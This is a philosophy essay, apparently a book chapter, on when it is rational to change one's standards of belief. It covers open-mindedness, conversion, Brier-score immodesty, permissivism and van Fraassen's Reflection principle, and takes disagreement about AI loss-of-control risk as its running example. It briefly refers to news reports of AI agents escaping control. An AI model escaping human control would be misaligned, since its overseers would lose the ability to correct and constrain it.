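### Who may refuse to listen

A calculation shows why the whole line of argument appeals to dogmatists. Suppose that Nadia, who studies propaganda, is 80% sure of the view that some films attack, and that she cares only about being right. If she doesn't watch them, her chance of being right stays at 0.8. If they inform her, they will halve her chance of error and make her right with a probability of 0.9. If they corrupt her, she will adopt the opposite view whatever the truth is, and she will be right with a probability of 0.2. Let r be her credence that the films would inform her.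 Watching them then gives her a chance of being right of

0.9r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.2 + 0.7r,

which is more than 0.8 only if r is above 6/7, or about 0.86.

If Nadia were only 60% sure of her view, the same reasoning would let her watch whenever r was above 0.5. If she were 99% sure, r would have to be above about 0.995. It makes sense that people with more to lose should accept less risk, provided they have good grounds for their confidence. But a conspiracy theorist who is 99% sure that the newspapers lie can do the same calculation. He will also estimate r by his own standards, and by those standards newspapers corrupt almost everyone who reads them, so he will conclude that it would be irrational to read one.

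Schwenkler thinks that what separates Nadia from the conspiracy theorist is knowledge. He starts from a simple case. A woman walks home to turn off her stove. If she knows that the stove is on, then the fact that it is on explains why she is going home. If she only believes it and the stove is off, the fact can't explain anything, because there is no such fact, and only her belief explains the walk. The same is true if she had turned it off and someone else happened to turn it on again, since she would then be right by luck. Schwenkler applies this to two pieces of reasoning, where P is any claim:

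- (K) P is true, so I should avoid whatever would make me deny it.
- (B) I believe P, so I should avoid whatever would make me deny it.

He thinks that (K) can be good reasoning but (B) can't, and that only someone who knows P can reason from P itself. If Nadia knows that the films are wrong, she may refuse to watch them for that reason. The conspiracy theorist has only his belief to reason from, even if one of his theories happens to be true.

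People can also use what they know about ways of learning. Someone with no idea how old the Earth is can choose a course based on geological evidence over one based on ancient myths because she knows that evidence is the better guide to such things. She doesn't have to set this knowledge aside to be fair to the myths. Schwenkler concludes that people should welcome a change of belief to the extent that it would come about through learning. A man who believes that there is no God but doesn't know it has good reason to read philosophical arguments for God's existence, but no such reason to spend his weekends with a manipulative cult, even though the cult might be right.

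Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, draws a bolder conclusion from a similar idea. On his definition, a person is open-minded towards an argument only if she is willing to become less confident in her own view after spending significant time on the argument, finding each step compelling and failing to find a flaw. Hardly anyone is open-minded in this sense towards a trick proof that 1 = 0, and nobody should be. Fantl argues that people sometimes shouldn't be open-minded towards arguments about controversial questions in politics, religion and science either. If someone knows that a conclusion is false, she knows that any argument for it is misleading, so she should not let the argument reduce her confidence.

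Fantl even thinks that being an amateur can help. Suppose that a woman with no training in statistics meets a statistical argument for psychic powers. If the argument were misleading, she would very probably miss the mistake, so her failure to find one is weak evidence that the argument is sound. That inference is correct, but Ballantyne (2024), in *Introduction to a Symposium on The Limitations of the Open Mind*, objects that the defence fails once amateurs reflect on their position. The woman might realise that a statistician who couldn't find a mistake would have to reconsider, and that she is excused only because she never studied the subject. She could also ask a statistician, which is better than relying on her own ignorance.

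Fantl also argues that people who know that an argument is misleading often shouldn't engage with it, because they would have to be insincere, disrespectful or ineffective. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, disagrees. McCormick thinks that someone whose friend has come to believe in QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of powerful child abusers, may have no honest way to be open-minded about it but can still talk it through with the friend compassionately and without deception. If so, people who know that they are right have less reason to avoid the other side, since they can listen without being willing to change their minds, although Nadia's difficulty was that she might change her mind anyway.

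The obvious objection to Schwenkler and Fantl is that the conspiracy theorist also thinks he knows things. Schwenkler answers that people can be wrong even about which beliefs they hold, so the advice to act on one's beliefs has the same defect. He adds that he meant to explain how it could ever be rational to refuse, not to give a method for recognising when it is. Fantl similarly doesn't offer his principles as complete advice. These are fair defences of a theory of rationality, but the fundamentalist and the secret agent still get the same instruction, and the fundamentalist will be at least as sure that she meets its condition. Fantl opens his book with a remark by Bertrand Russell, who accepted that open-mindedness has limits in theory but thought it almost always wise to recommend it in practice, because people have too little of it. Since most people overestimate how much they know,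 Russell's advice seems right.

For broadly religious reasons, Schwenkler had hoped to show that nobody could be so badly misled that it would be irrational for them to choose the experience that would correct them. He now thinks that some people have "no way out", because they know too little to recognise what would help. Such a person might still choose the experience for another reason, such as an invitation from someone she loves.

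In the dispute about AI, neither side can plausibly claim to know the outcome. A sceptic who won't read the case for doom may know that a particular company has exaggerated what its product can do, but he doesn't know that people will keep control of every future system, so he can't treat that as a fact. A worried person who won't read Narayanan and Kapoor, for fear of becoming complacent, doesn't know that they are wrong either. MIRI's argument and theirs are both set out in numbered or separable claims that a stranger can check, and reading them takes an afternoon or two. Both refusals are therefore hard to defend as ways of protecting true beliefs. Owen might reasonably skip another alarming essay because he needs to sleep, but that reason concerns his health and would not excuse him from reading an essay that disagreed with him.

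## Whether the old or the new standards should judge the change

Suppose Ruth reads the essays and finds few facts in them to dispute. She and her friend still disagree, because he draws conclusions about systems that nobody has built yet from arguments about goals and incentives, while she is used to trusting a claim only when someone has measured something. His confidence is reckless by her standards, while by his she is waiting for proof that would arrive too late to be useful. She has to use some standards to decide whether to start reasoning as he does, and her choice of standards seems to settle the answer, since she would reject the change by her own and approve it by his.

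### Believing what now looks absurd

The history of science contains many changes like this that nearly everyone now approves of, and the philosopher Bas van Fraassen starts from them in *The Empirical Stance* (2002). Physicists once thought it absurd that a body would keep moving if nothing acted on it. Later they thought it absurd that two events could be simultaneous for one observer but not for another. These claims seemed absurd, and not just false, because they conflicted with the physicists' concepts of motion and time. Van Fraassen asks how anyone could rationally come even to entertain a belief they now consider absurd.

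Standard decision theory offers no obvious answer. Van Fraassen's *Précis* of the book explains that the physicist would have to calculate from the probabilities and values he holds before the change, which the change itself puts in question. Conditionalisation cannot help either if he gives the new theory a probability of 0, because the formula multiplies by that 0 whatever the evidence. Once he has accepted the new theory, he can make sense of the old one and approve of having left it. Before that, van Fraassen thinks, the physicist could make the change but not justify it.

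Van Fraassen nevertheless considers these changes rational, and concludes that theories of rationality must allow for them. His view, called voluntarism, is that people have some freedom in how they form beliefs. As Lipton explains in *Epistemic Options*, voluntarists hold that the principles of rationality rule out inconsistent combinations of beliefs but don't determine a single policy for forming beliefs, so people have to choose one. Galileo praised Copernicus for trusting reason over the evidence of his senses, and van Fraassen doubts that any rule of method could have shown an opponent of Copernicus to be irrational. He considers people definitely irrational only when they sabotage themselves by their own standards.

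Freedom to choose does not explain how the absurd theory comes to look like an option, so van Fraassen turns to emotion. He borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's idea that an emotion changes how a situation appears to the person in it, including what seems possible or disastrous. An angry man may see a theft as an act of justice, though he would have condemned it an hour earlier. Something must similarly change how the new theory appears to the physicist before he can weigh its advantages. Van Fraassen calls whatever causes this change "emotion", even if the physicist feels nothing in particular.

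The philosopher Ernan McMullin objected that scientists can judge that an old theory is no longer worth keeping. In his *Reply to Chakravartty, Jauernig, and McMullin* (2004), van Fraassen agrees that this judgement is rational but says that anyone who can see the rival's advantages is already less committed to the old theory. He also admits that he never asked whether Galileo or the contemporaries of Copernicus felt the despair he describes. He had meant that the new theory was logically absurd given the old one. But what these astronomers felt matters more than he allows. If astronomers took a century and a half to move from Ptolemy to Copernicus, as the historian Thomas Kuhn estimated, most of them never had to accept the whole change at once. An astronomer who used some of Copernicus's methods while still believing that the Earth stood still could reason his way to the next step.

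*Being moved by a way the world is not* (Jones 2009) raises the more serious difficulty that van Fraassen gives no reason to trust the emotional change. One of van Fraassen's own examples is Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, in which a young man turns into a giant insect. His father cannot reason his way from "this is my son, who is ill" to "this is not my son", but he gets there through his daughter's despair and his own anger at what is happening to the family. Van Fraassen thinks it hard to deny, looking back, that the father's decision was rational. Many readers would readily deny it, and would say that anger had stopped him from seeing that the insect was still his son.

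Jones proposes a repair for the early stages of a change of view. Jones, an atheist, loves William Everson's poem "A Canticle to the Waterbirds", which describes the birds of the Pacific coast praising God in places no priest can reach. Jones argues that being moved by the poem shows that a reader regards it as a successful portrayal of the world, and so has some reason to take it seriously while still believing it false. This is a sensible account of why people begin to explore an idea, but a portrayal can succeed by being vivid. A good ghost film frightens people who know that there are no ghosts, but gives them no reason to look for one afterwards. If a feeling opened Ruth's mind to her friend's outlook, she would still have to find out whether the outlook was right.

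### Revolutions and conversions

Scientists who accept a revolution can at least explain afterwards what was right about the old theory, but not every convert can do this. Faulkner (2019), in *The nature and rationality of conversion*, distinguishes two ways in which a way of thinking can be unintelligible. A new way of thinking is "prospectively unintelligible" to a person if it yields some judgement that she cannot see to be true, or reason her way to, from her old way of thinking. Saul, for example, understood what the followers of Jesus claimed, but not how anyone could believe it. A way of thinking is "retrospectively unintelligible" if someone who has left it can no longer make sense of it.

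Faulkner uses "conversion" more narrowly than usual, for a change in which the person cannot understand the new view beforehand, cannot understand the old view afterwards, and cannot choose to make the change. If the person still cannot understand the new view beforehand, but can either choose the change or understand the old view afterwards (not both), Faulkner calls it a revolution.

| Change | Can the person choose it? | Does the old view still make sense afterwards? | Faulkner's term |
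|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a new scientific paradigm | No | Yes | Revolution |
| Becoming a vampire | Yes, by choosing to be bitten | No | Revolution |
| Saul's change on the road to Damascus | No | No | Conversion |

Faulkner thinks both kinds of revolution can be justified. The would-be vampire can have practical reasons for her choice, such as curiosity about who she will become. The scientist can have evidential reasons, because the old and new theories share some standards that provide a route from one to the other, even if nobody could see it at the time. Faulkner compares the moment of change to a student suddenly seeing from a diagram why a theorem is true. The reasons already existed, and the diagram made her aware of them.

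A convert in the strict sense has neither kind of justification. She had no way to reason to the new view beforehand, she shares no standard with her old self by which to defend it now, and she did not choose it. She will usually have a story about the change, as the apostle Paul could say that sin had blinded him when he was Saul. Faulkner replies that in such a story the convert only accuses her old self of massive error and explains how the error arose and ended. To make sense of the old view, Paul would have to use a standard that Saul also accepted to show what Saul had got right or why his mistakes were reasonable.

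Ruth can listen for this difference when her friend describes how he changed his mind. "I was in denial" explains his old view as an error, and she could tell a similar story about him. "I was right that the early models couldn't finish a long task, and I stopped relying on that when they could" is a much better explanation, because she can agree with both halves.

It is less clear how many people are converts in Faulkner's strict sense. To support the idea that they exist, Faulkner uses an example from Michael Lynch. Abel, newly converted to fundamentalist Christianity, believes that the Earth is 7,000 years old because he considers the Bible the most reliable guide to such matters. Cain relies on fossils and historical records. Lynch calls their disagreement "deep" if it meets four conditions: they both want the truth about the Earth's age; their methods give incompatible answers; they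 accept no further principle that would settle the matter; and each can defend his method only by relying on it. Faulkner assumes that Cain could then reach Abel's belief only by conversion.

Real disagreements probably seldom meet the third condition. Abel presumably lets physical evidence overrule a document when he is buying an old house, and Cain can ask him why the Earth should be different. Any answer Abel gives will have to draw on principles that both men understand, so Cain can examine it. Faulkner allows for this to some extent by making unintelligibility relative to a particular person at a particular time. Abel may, with help, be able to reason his way next year to a view he cannot reach this year.

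Faulkner gives practical reason a small role in strict conversions. Faulkner's example is Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow, whose people had understood courage as the conduct of a warrior in battle. Once they moved to a reservation, nobody could be courageous in that way. Plenty Coups had dreamed of a chickadee, a bird that learns from others, and he came to think that courage lay in listening and learning what the Crow had to do to survive. The philosopher Jonathan Lear describes his attitude as "radical hope", the hope of a revival in some form he could not yet understand. Faulkner argues that when an old way of thinking is in crisis and another is in view, such hope can justify taking part in the new one's practices. It can't justify the change of mind itself, which may or may not follow, just as a person who goes to bed may or may not fall asleep.

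This suits the Crow, who had to find a way to live, better than it suits a dispute about facts. Owen can't sleep, so his life may well be in crisis, and the hope of a calmer one could justify a year away from AI safety. But his exhaustion is not evidence that his beliefs about AI are in trouble. Faulkner also points out that two ways of thinking can have no common measure and both be respectable, as when people refuse to put a price on a friendship but price everything else. This is true of ways of valuing things, but if Owen and his sister disagree about whether people will lose control of AI, at least one of them must be wrong.

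### Why standards favour themselves

People's standards seldom recommend a replacement, for a mathematical reason. In a 1971 paper, the philosopher David Lewis discussed inductive methods, which are rules for making predictions from evidence. He called a method immodest if someone who uses it to estimate the accuracy of various methods will not rate any other method above it. Lewis thought people couldn't fully trust a method that lacked this property, just as they couldn't fully trust a consumer magazine that recommended a different one.

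To see why credences behave like this, one needs a measure of accuracy. A common one is the Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade forecasts. If a person has credence q in a claim, her penalty is (1 − q)² if the claim turns out true and q² if it turns out false, so a lower score is better. Someone with credence p in the same claim can work out what penalty to expect for q:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

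The term p(1 − p) on the right-hand side does not depend on q, and (p − q)² is 0 only when q equals p. So everyone expects her own credence to get a lower penalty than any other.

Suppose Owen's credence that people will permanently lose control of AI is 0.4 and his sister's is 0.02.

| Who is estimating | Expected penalty for 0.02 | Expected penalty for 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Owen's sister, from 0.02 | 0.0196 | 0.164 |
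| Owen, from 0.4 | 0.384 | 0.24 |

Each of them expects switching to the other's credence to increase their penalty by about 0.144. His sister's credence isn't better just because she expects a penalty of only 0.0196 for hers while Owen expects 0.24 for his. Her figure is low only because she is so sure of herself, and someone completely certain of a falsehood would expect a penalty of 0. If people do lose control of AI, her actual penalty will be 0.96 and Owen's 0.36. If they don't, hers will be 0.0004 and his 0.16.

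The same holds for standards of evidence. Before Ruth's two colleagues, Femi and Greta, read about the escaped AI agents, both gave a probability of 0.1 that people will lose control. Femi thinks such a report is equally likely whether or not people will lose control, so he stays at 0.1 whether or not it appears. Greta gives the report a probability of 0.9 if people will lose control and 0.1 if they won't, so she moves to 0.5 if it appears and to about 0.012 if it doesn't.

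Before either of them has seen the report, Femi expects a penalty of 0.09 from his own plan. He gives the report an even chance of appearing and thinks it irrelevant, so he expects Greta's plan to bring a penalty of 0.25 if the report appears and about 0.098 if it doesn't, or 0.174 on average. Greta gives the report a probability of 0.18. She expects a penalty of 0.18 × 0.25 + 0.82 × 0.012, or about 0.055, from her own plan and 0.09 from Femi's. Although they agree completely about how likely the danger is, each has good grounds, by their own standards, for refusing to adopt the other's way of interpreting the news.

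The result depends on the measure. If the penalty were simply the distance from the truth, 1 − q for a true claim and q for a false one, Owen would expect a penalty of 0.48 for his own credence of 0.4 and only 0.4 for a credence of 0. He would therefore expect to become more accurate by becoming certain that there was no danger, even though he had learned nothing. Most philosophers who work on accuracy regard this as a reason to reject the measure. Choosing a measure partly because it lets people approve of their own credences is somewhat circular, but it would be worse to choose one that leads Owen to move from 0.4 to 0 for no reason.

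Immodesty also doesn't stop people from learning. Owen's sister can expect a doctor to be more accurate than she is about a rash, since the doctor will examine it and knows things that she doesn't. But she can't expect to become more accurate by changing her credence without new evidence. This is the difficulty with deliberately changing standards, and it makes people's approval of their own standards before a change as weak a guide as a convert's approval of the new ones afterward.

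### Whether the evidence allows more than one answer

If Owen and his sister have the same evidence, it matters whether both could be responding to it rationally. According to the uniqueness thesis, they could not, because any body of evidence justifies at most one attitude to a claim. Permissivists think evidence sometimes justifies more than one. *Epistemic permissiveness and the problem of philosophical disagreement* quotes Gideon Rosen, who considers it obvious that reasonable people can disagree from the same evidence. Palaeontologists, for instance, have argued for decades about what killed the dinosaurs, and it is hard to believe that everyone on one side was unreasonable.

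William James suggested one possible source of such differences. People want to believe truths and to avoid errors, and these aims conflict, since a person can avoid all error by believing nothing. Suppose that a true belief is worth t to someone, a false one is worth −f, and suspending judgement is worth 0. She should then believe a claim when its probability is above f / (t + f). If t and f are equal, the threshold is 0.5, but if f is nine times t, it is 0.9. Two people who agree that a claim is 70% likely could therefore differ over whether to believe it. Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the “Jamesian Goals”*, asks whether more than one way of weighting the two aims is rational. If it is, permissivists have an argument about when to believe something outright, but Owen and his sister differ over the probability itself.

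Roger White, a defender of uniqueness, has argued that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. If the evidence permits either of two opposite beliefs, a person might as well take at random one of two pills, each of which produces one of the beliefs. The permissivist Miriam Schoenfield replies that the pills would not look equally good to the person choosing, because by her own standards one of the beliefs is more likely to be true. That person can grant that someone with different standards is also rational without treating the choice as a toss-up. The reply is good, and it relies on immodesty, which also explains why the person would refuse to change standards on purpose.

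Horowitz (2013), in *Immoderately rational*, poses a harder problem for permissivists. A company offers to scramble a customer's brain so that he will always believe what his evidence supports, and a woman considers the treatment as a birthday present for her little brother, who reasons badly. Suppose that her credence in some claim is 0.02, that bad reasoning has led him to 0.1, and that the evidence permits both 0.02 and 0.4. The treatment might move him to 0.4, which would raise the inaccuracy penalty she expects for him from 0.026 to 0.164. By her lights he would have become more rational but less accurate, so it is unclear why she should want him to be rational.

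Horowitz argues that people who accept uniqueness can explain the value of rationality, since for them it means believing what the evidence supports. Extreme permissivists can say that only rational people have credences they can approve of from the inside. Moderate permissivists, who allow a limited range of rational responses, have more trouble explaining what is good about that range. *Permissivism and the Truth-Connection* treats a similar demand, to explain why rational beliefs are valuable for getting at the truth, as a way to make progress in the dispute. A moderate permissivist can answer that the brother makes mistakes about many things and would gain overall. That may be so, but his sister would still expect him to gain more from a treatment that gave him her standards.

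Callahan (2019), in *Epistemic Existentialism*, defends a version of permissivism in which a person's standards depend partly on her choices and commitments. What it is rational for her to believe on the same evidence is therefore partly up to her, and can change as she commits herself differently. If her standards were merely a fact about her psychology, like her accent, it would be puzzling that they could affect what is rational for her to believe.

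These views differ on whether Ruth should deliberately adopt her friend's standards. If uniqueness is true, she should adopt them if and only if they are correct, which doesn't help her until she knows whether they are. On Schoenfield's view, she may keep her own standards, and if she woke up with her friend's, she might be rational to keep those too. But she has no reason to switch, and she would expect to become less accurate if she did. Only Callahan's view seems to let Ruth make the change by an act of commitment.

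Commitment probably cannot do this much when the question is one of fact. A couple's commitment to each other helps make their marriage a good one, but Ruth's commitment to a way of weighing evidence does not make AI more or less dangerous, and just before she makes it she will expect to become less accurate. Callahan's proposal is more plausible where a person's present standards leave a matter open. A biologist who thinks two research programmes are equally promising can commit to one, and then reasonably demand more evidence than an outsider would before giving it up. If Ruth were torn between two degrees of caution, she could settle on one in the same way, but that would be a much smaller change than the one her friend is asking for.

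Van Fraassen's voluntarism faces a similar worry. In *Stance relativism*, Chakravartty (2004) asks whether people with rival outlooks have any grounds for criticising each other if they choose how to form beliefs and logic doesn't settle the choice. Van Fraassen rejects the advice to choose whichever policy for forming beliefs is most likely to succeed according to one's present opinions, because it is useless to someone who is wondering whether to give those opinions up. He thinks people can criticise each other by appealing to whatever they have in common.

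### What both sides can check

Van Fraassen imagines Alice, who has settled on one outlook. She admits that others are logically possible, and criticises them using the parts of her outlook that their supporters share. Supporters who don't share those parts need a different criticism. Alice can criticise other outlooks without giving up any of her values, and she has to accept criticism on the same terms. She will never answer every possible opponent, and needs to answer only actual ones.

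Ruth and her friend share many standards. They both think that a quotation should match its source, that an argument shouldn't assume its conclusion, and that five news stories about one incident are evidence of one incident. Each can therefore find mistakes that the other should correct by their own standards. Ruth might find that her friend has counted the same escape five times, in which case he should lower his credence, or he might find that she ignored a measurement because she disliked what it implied. They may still disagree afterwards, but they will have a better idea of how much of the disagreement was about standards.

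Shared rules can also permit more change than they seem to. The Protestant reformers' rule that Scripture alone had authority protected their accepted teaching against clever new readings, but it also allowed anyone to reject part of that teaching by showing that it was itself only a reading. Van Fraassen sees the same double effect in Newton's rule that scientists should keep conclusions drawn from observation until new observations make them more exact or reveal exceptions. The rule supports the established theory and also describes how to overthrow it. Ruth's habit of trusting what people have measured could work similarly. It justifies her doubts about AI in 2050, but it also requires her to look at measurements of what AI agents can do today. A person's old standards may thus give her reason to revise them, which the original dilemma ruled out. Schwenkler also resists van Fraassen's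 conclusion that no such change can be rational by the standards a person has beforehand.

Another test is whether the new view can explain why the old one worked as well as it did. Van Fraassen requires this of any scientific theory proposed to replace another. Einstein's theory passes easily. It predicts that a clock on a train moving at 30 metres per second runs slow by about five parts in a thousand trillion, which is too little for anyone using Newton's physics to have noticed. A follower of Newton could do that calculation before changing his mind, and it would remove one of his objections.

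If Ruth's friend is right, he should be able to explain why waiting for measurements has so often been worthwhile and why it would fail in this case. If Owen's sister is right, she should be able to explain why people who worried about uncontrolled AI agents foresaw some of the trouble of 2026. But this test is demanding only if the explanation could have failed. A conspiracy theorist can explain every success of ordinary journalism by saying that the conspirators allowed it, but he could have said the same about anything else.

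People might also judge the change by looking at the convert. Shields (2025) argues in *On the value of changing your mind* that the best sign that someone cares about the truth is that she changes her mind in response to evidence when she is likely to lose something by it. Diane Ravitch, a historian of education who had served in the first Bush administration, spent years arguing for more standardised testing and then became a fierce critic of it after seeing the results. Someone who wanted only to please her allies would hardly have done that. But her change of mind is better evidence about her than about testing. People have also given up their homes and families for cults, so a large sacrifice shows that a convert is sincere but not that her judgement is sound. Shields requires that the convert be responding to evidence, and people who disagree about standards may also disagree about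 whether she was.

The most useful shared test is probably a record of predictions that both sides agree how to score. Suppose Ruth and her friend choose ten events that will either happen or not within a year. Reasoning by her standards, Ruth gives each a probability of 0.3, and he gives each 0.7. Seven of them happen. Ruth's average Brier penalty is 0.37 and her friend's is 0.21. If she had thought beforehand that there was a 0.1 chance that his figures were the right ones and a 0.9 chance that hers were, and if the events were independent of each other, then

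new odds = (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.7 / 0.3)⁷ × (0.3 / 0.7)³ ≈ 0.11 × 29.6 ≈ 3.3,

and her credence in his figures rises from 0.1 to about 0.77. She has simply conditionalised, using the standards she started with, and they have led her to trust his standards for questions of this kind. Immodesty doesn't prevent this, because she has learned something new. She did need to start with some credence that he might be right. Had it been 0, no number of successful predictions would have moved her.

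Such a record is most informative about questions like the ones that produced it. Forecasts about AI systems over a year or two can show who understands what the systems will be able to do, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction. A friend who was right about next year's models could still be wrong about whether governments will be able to control them. Ruth's experience of working with health ministries may be a better guide to that question than his reading. She can rely on his judgement about the models and her own about governments without adopting his worldview or claiming that hers was right all along.

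## Deferring to the beliefs you expect to have later

A record of successful forecasts can give Ruth a reason to trust her friend. She might also treat a forecast about herself as evidence. Suppose she is fairly sure that she would be much more worried about AI after three months at his organisation. She would know more by then, so it seems odd for her to wait until then to become more worried.

### The Reflection principle

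In "Belief and the Will" (1984), van Fraassen proposed a rule for such cases, the Reflection principle. On the supposition that her credence in a claim will be x at some later time, a person's credence in that claim should be x now. In symbols,

P(H | P_later(H) = x) = x.

She treats her later self as an expert, much as most people treat a weather forecaster. If the forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60%, so do they.

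People rarely know what they will believe later, but they often have some idea of the possibilities. By the ordinary rules of probability, Ruth's credence in H is the average of her credences in H on each possibility, weighted by how likely she thinks the possibility is:

P(H) = Σ P(P_later(H) = x) × P(H | P_later(H) = x).

Reflection allows her to replace the last term with x, which gives

P(H) = Σ P(P_later(H) = x) × x.

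Ruth's present credence should therefore equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose H is the claim that people will permanently lose control of advanced AI. Ruth thinks the three months are equally likely to leave her at 0.6 or to show her that the arguments fail and leave her at 0.02. Her credence now should be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.31, but it is 0.1. To keep it there, she would have to think she had only about a 14% chance of ending up at 0.6.

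Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, also defends a more general rule, that a person's present opinion should lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to hold. He imagines a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news, although his own procedures will bring the figure below 20% by morning whatever data come in overnight. Those procedures are faulty whether or not it rains. Ruth's credence in H passes this test, since 0.1 lies between 0.02 and 0.6. It would fail if she stayed at 0.1 while believing that everyone who worked there, herself included, came back worried. But the rule applies to all her opinions, including how much she expects to gain from a bet. Van Fraassen uses such expectations to derive the 1984 principle from the rule for people whose credences are exact, so Ruth breaks the general rule too, although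 her credence in H alone does not show it.

### The betting argument

Van Fraassen first defended Reflection with a "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look fair to the person who accepts them but together are certain to lose her money. Suppose Ruth stays at 0.1 because she partly distrusts the worried person she might become. On the supposition that she ends up at 0.02, she gives H a credence of 0.02. On the supposition that she ends up at 0.6, she gives it only 0.18. A bookmaker who knows this draws up a ticket that pays £1 if H is true, and offers her three deals:

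1. Today, Ruth sells him the ticket for 18p, and they agree to cancel the sale if she does not end up at 0.6. The price looks fair to her because 0.18 is her credence in H on that supposition.
2. Today, they also bet 21p at even odds on where she will end up. Ruth wins if it is 0.6. This looks fair because she thinks the chances are equal.
3. In three months, if she is at 0.6, she buys the ticket back for 60p, which by then looks fair too.

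If Ruth ends up at 0.02, they cancel the sale and she loses the 21p bet. If she ends up at 0.6, she has received 18p for the ticket and won 21p, but she pays 60p to buy the ticket back, so she again loses 21p. The loss is the same whether or not H is true, because by then the ticket is either void or she has bought it back. The 21p corresponds to the gap between her credence of 0.1 and the 0.31 that Reflection requires.

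Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that someone who sees the whole sequence coming will refuse the opening deals. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, instead examines the source of the certain loss. The first two deals don't guarantee a loss, since they leave Ruth 39p better off if she reaches 0.6 and people keep control of AI. She is certain to lose only because of the third deal, which she would make with a credence she already distrusts. Briggs concludes that the bets reveal self-doubt rather than incoherence. Ruth's present beliefs are consistent, and people who have reason to expect their judgement to fail ought to doubt it.

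A similar betting argument supports conditionalisation, and Briggs thinks that one does reveal incoherence. Mahtani argues in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* that the test for separating the two kinds of argument demands too much coherence and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* reaches the same verdict as Briggs for a different reason, arguing that without assumptions of infallibility the argument for Reflection fails but the argument for conditionalisation survives. Van Fraassen had stopped relying on bets by 1995 because he thought they tied questions about opinion to an oversimplified theory of decisions.

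### Drugs, dinners and Sirens

Most philosophers reject Reflection as a general rule because of its counterexamples. David Christensen imagines a drug called LSQ, which makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Under Reflection, someone who knows that she is about to take LSQ should already be 99% sure that she can fly, but the drug gives her no evidence that she can. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) describes a man who knows that he can't drive safely after ten drinks, and also knows that after ten drinks he will be sure that he can.

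In William Talbott's example, which involves no drug, a woman is eating spaghetti for dinner. She expects to forget this meal and to remember only that she has spaghetti about one evening in ten. Her later credence that she ate spaghetti tonight will then be 0.1, and reasonably so. Reflection would require her to have that same credence now, while she is eating the spaghetti.

Ulysses breaks the rule too. He believes that steering towards the rocks would be a disaster, but he expects that once he hears the Sirens, he will believe it would bring him happiness. He has himself tied to the mast because he doesn't defer to that later belief. He would have no more reason to defer if the change were permanent, as it is in Paul's version.

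Van Fraassen tries to defend the principle against all of these cases. He suggests that a year from now the diner should have no definite opinion about this evening, only about how often she ate spaghetti. Such a vague opinion would be compatible with her certainty tonight. This seems strained, since someone who knows that she had spaghetti on one evening in ten has a good reason to be 10% confident that she had it on this one.

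Van Fraassen replies to the drug and Sirens examples that if a person will not be in control of her mind, what she says then will no more express her opinions than talking in her sleep would, so Reflection doesn't apply. If she will be in control, she should commit herself now to changing her mind only for good reasons. He imagines a scientist whose team discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to believe in materialism. The scientist rejects materialism and learns that his own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks the scientist should say that, having been warned, he will take care not to let his diet determine what he believes, rather than predict that he will become a materialist.

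This is good advice for the scientist, who knows which influence to guard against and can discount it, but it helps Ruth much less. If she converted, she would sincerely hold her new opinions and regard them as her own. She can promise to change her mind only for good reasons, but she worries that the three months would change what she considers a good reason.

### Deferring only to a better-informed self

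The counterexamples suggest that you should defer to a later self only when that self deserves it. Elga (2007) points out in *Reflection and Disagreement* that people who treat a forecaster as an expert trust both her information and her judgement, and that either can fail without the other. Suppose a man has secretly been seeding the clouds to make rain. The forecaster's judgement may be excellent, but she doesn't know about the seeding, so he should ask what she would predict if she did.

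We can ask the same question about our later selves. Talbott's diner should believe what her later self, who has forgotten the meal, would believe if she regained tonight's memories. That later self would be sure that she ate spaghetti.

Owen can use this repair. He expects that after a year away from AI safety, the papers that now alarm him would look like hype. Some of that change might come from sleeping properly, which would probably improve his judgement, but some might come from forgetting what the papers said. So he shouldn't simply adopt the calm he expects to feel. He should try to predict what he would think if he reread the papers after a year of good sleep, though that may be hard.

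Lost information is an easier problem than failures of judgement. For the latter, Briggs proposes Qualified Reflection, which requires people to defer to their later credences only if they are certain that they will conditionalise using the conditional credences they have today, and that whatever they then take as evidence will be true.

If Ruth is certain that both conditions hold, then she is certain that her future credence in H will be 0.6 exactly when she learns one of the facts that, by her present standards, would make H 60% likely. Her credence in H given any one of those facts is already 0.6, so it is also 0.6 given that she will learn one of them, even if she doesn't know which. The drug violates one of the two conditions, depending on whether it makes people reason badly from true evidence or gives them false evidence.

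Hardly anyone can be certain that she will always reason well, so Briggs adds a version for everyone else, Distorted Reflection:

P(H | P_later(H) = x) = x − D.

Here D is the amount by which a person expects x to exceed the credence that her evidence will really support. Briggs applies this to Maher's example of a magician named Persi. You are 90% sure that Persi knows how a fair coin landed, but he is so eloquent that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If he says heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he guessed correctly and a 5% chance that he guessed wrongly. Your credence in heads now, given that you will become certain of it, should therefore be 0.95. D is then 0.05, so you should trust your later belief almost completely.

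Elga likewise thinks that complete deference is rarely right. If his forecaster announced that it would rain aubergines, he would conclude that she had gone mad, and he would think the same of himself if he learned that he would soon believe it. Spohn (2023) also treats it as well known that Reflection holds only under restrictions, and tries to complete it with a similar backward-looking principle.

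### Learning or distortion

Briggs gives an example close to Ruth's situation. In it, you are an agnostic considering a doctorate at William James University, where all the professors hold that people may choose what to believe. You expect that studying there would make you 90% confident that God exists. Under Reflection, your enrolment would count as evidence that God exists, which is absurd.

Briggs describes three ways to see the university. If you think it would ruin your judgement, it resembles the drug, and you should not defer. If you think it would teach you to notice a kind of evidence you now miss, you should defer: supposing that your later credence will be 0.9, your credence should be 0.9. If you think it might do some of both, you should defer in part, as with Persi. All three answers are sensible, but the agnostic still has to decide which description fits the university.

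Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let c be Ruth's credence that, if she ends up at 0.6, she will have got there by learning. If she will have got there by distortion, her worry will tell her nothing about AI, and on that supposition she should keep her present credence, p. For simplicity, suppose that she fully trusts the self who would end up at 0.02. Then

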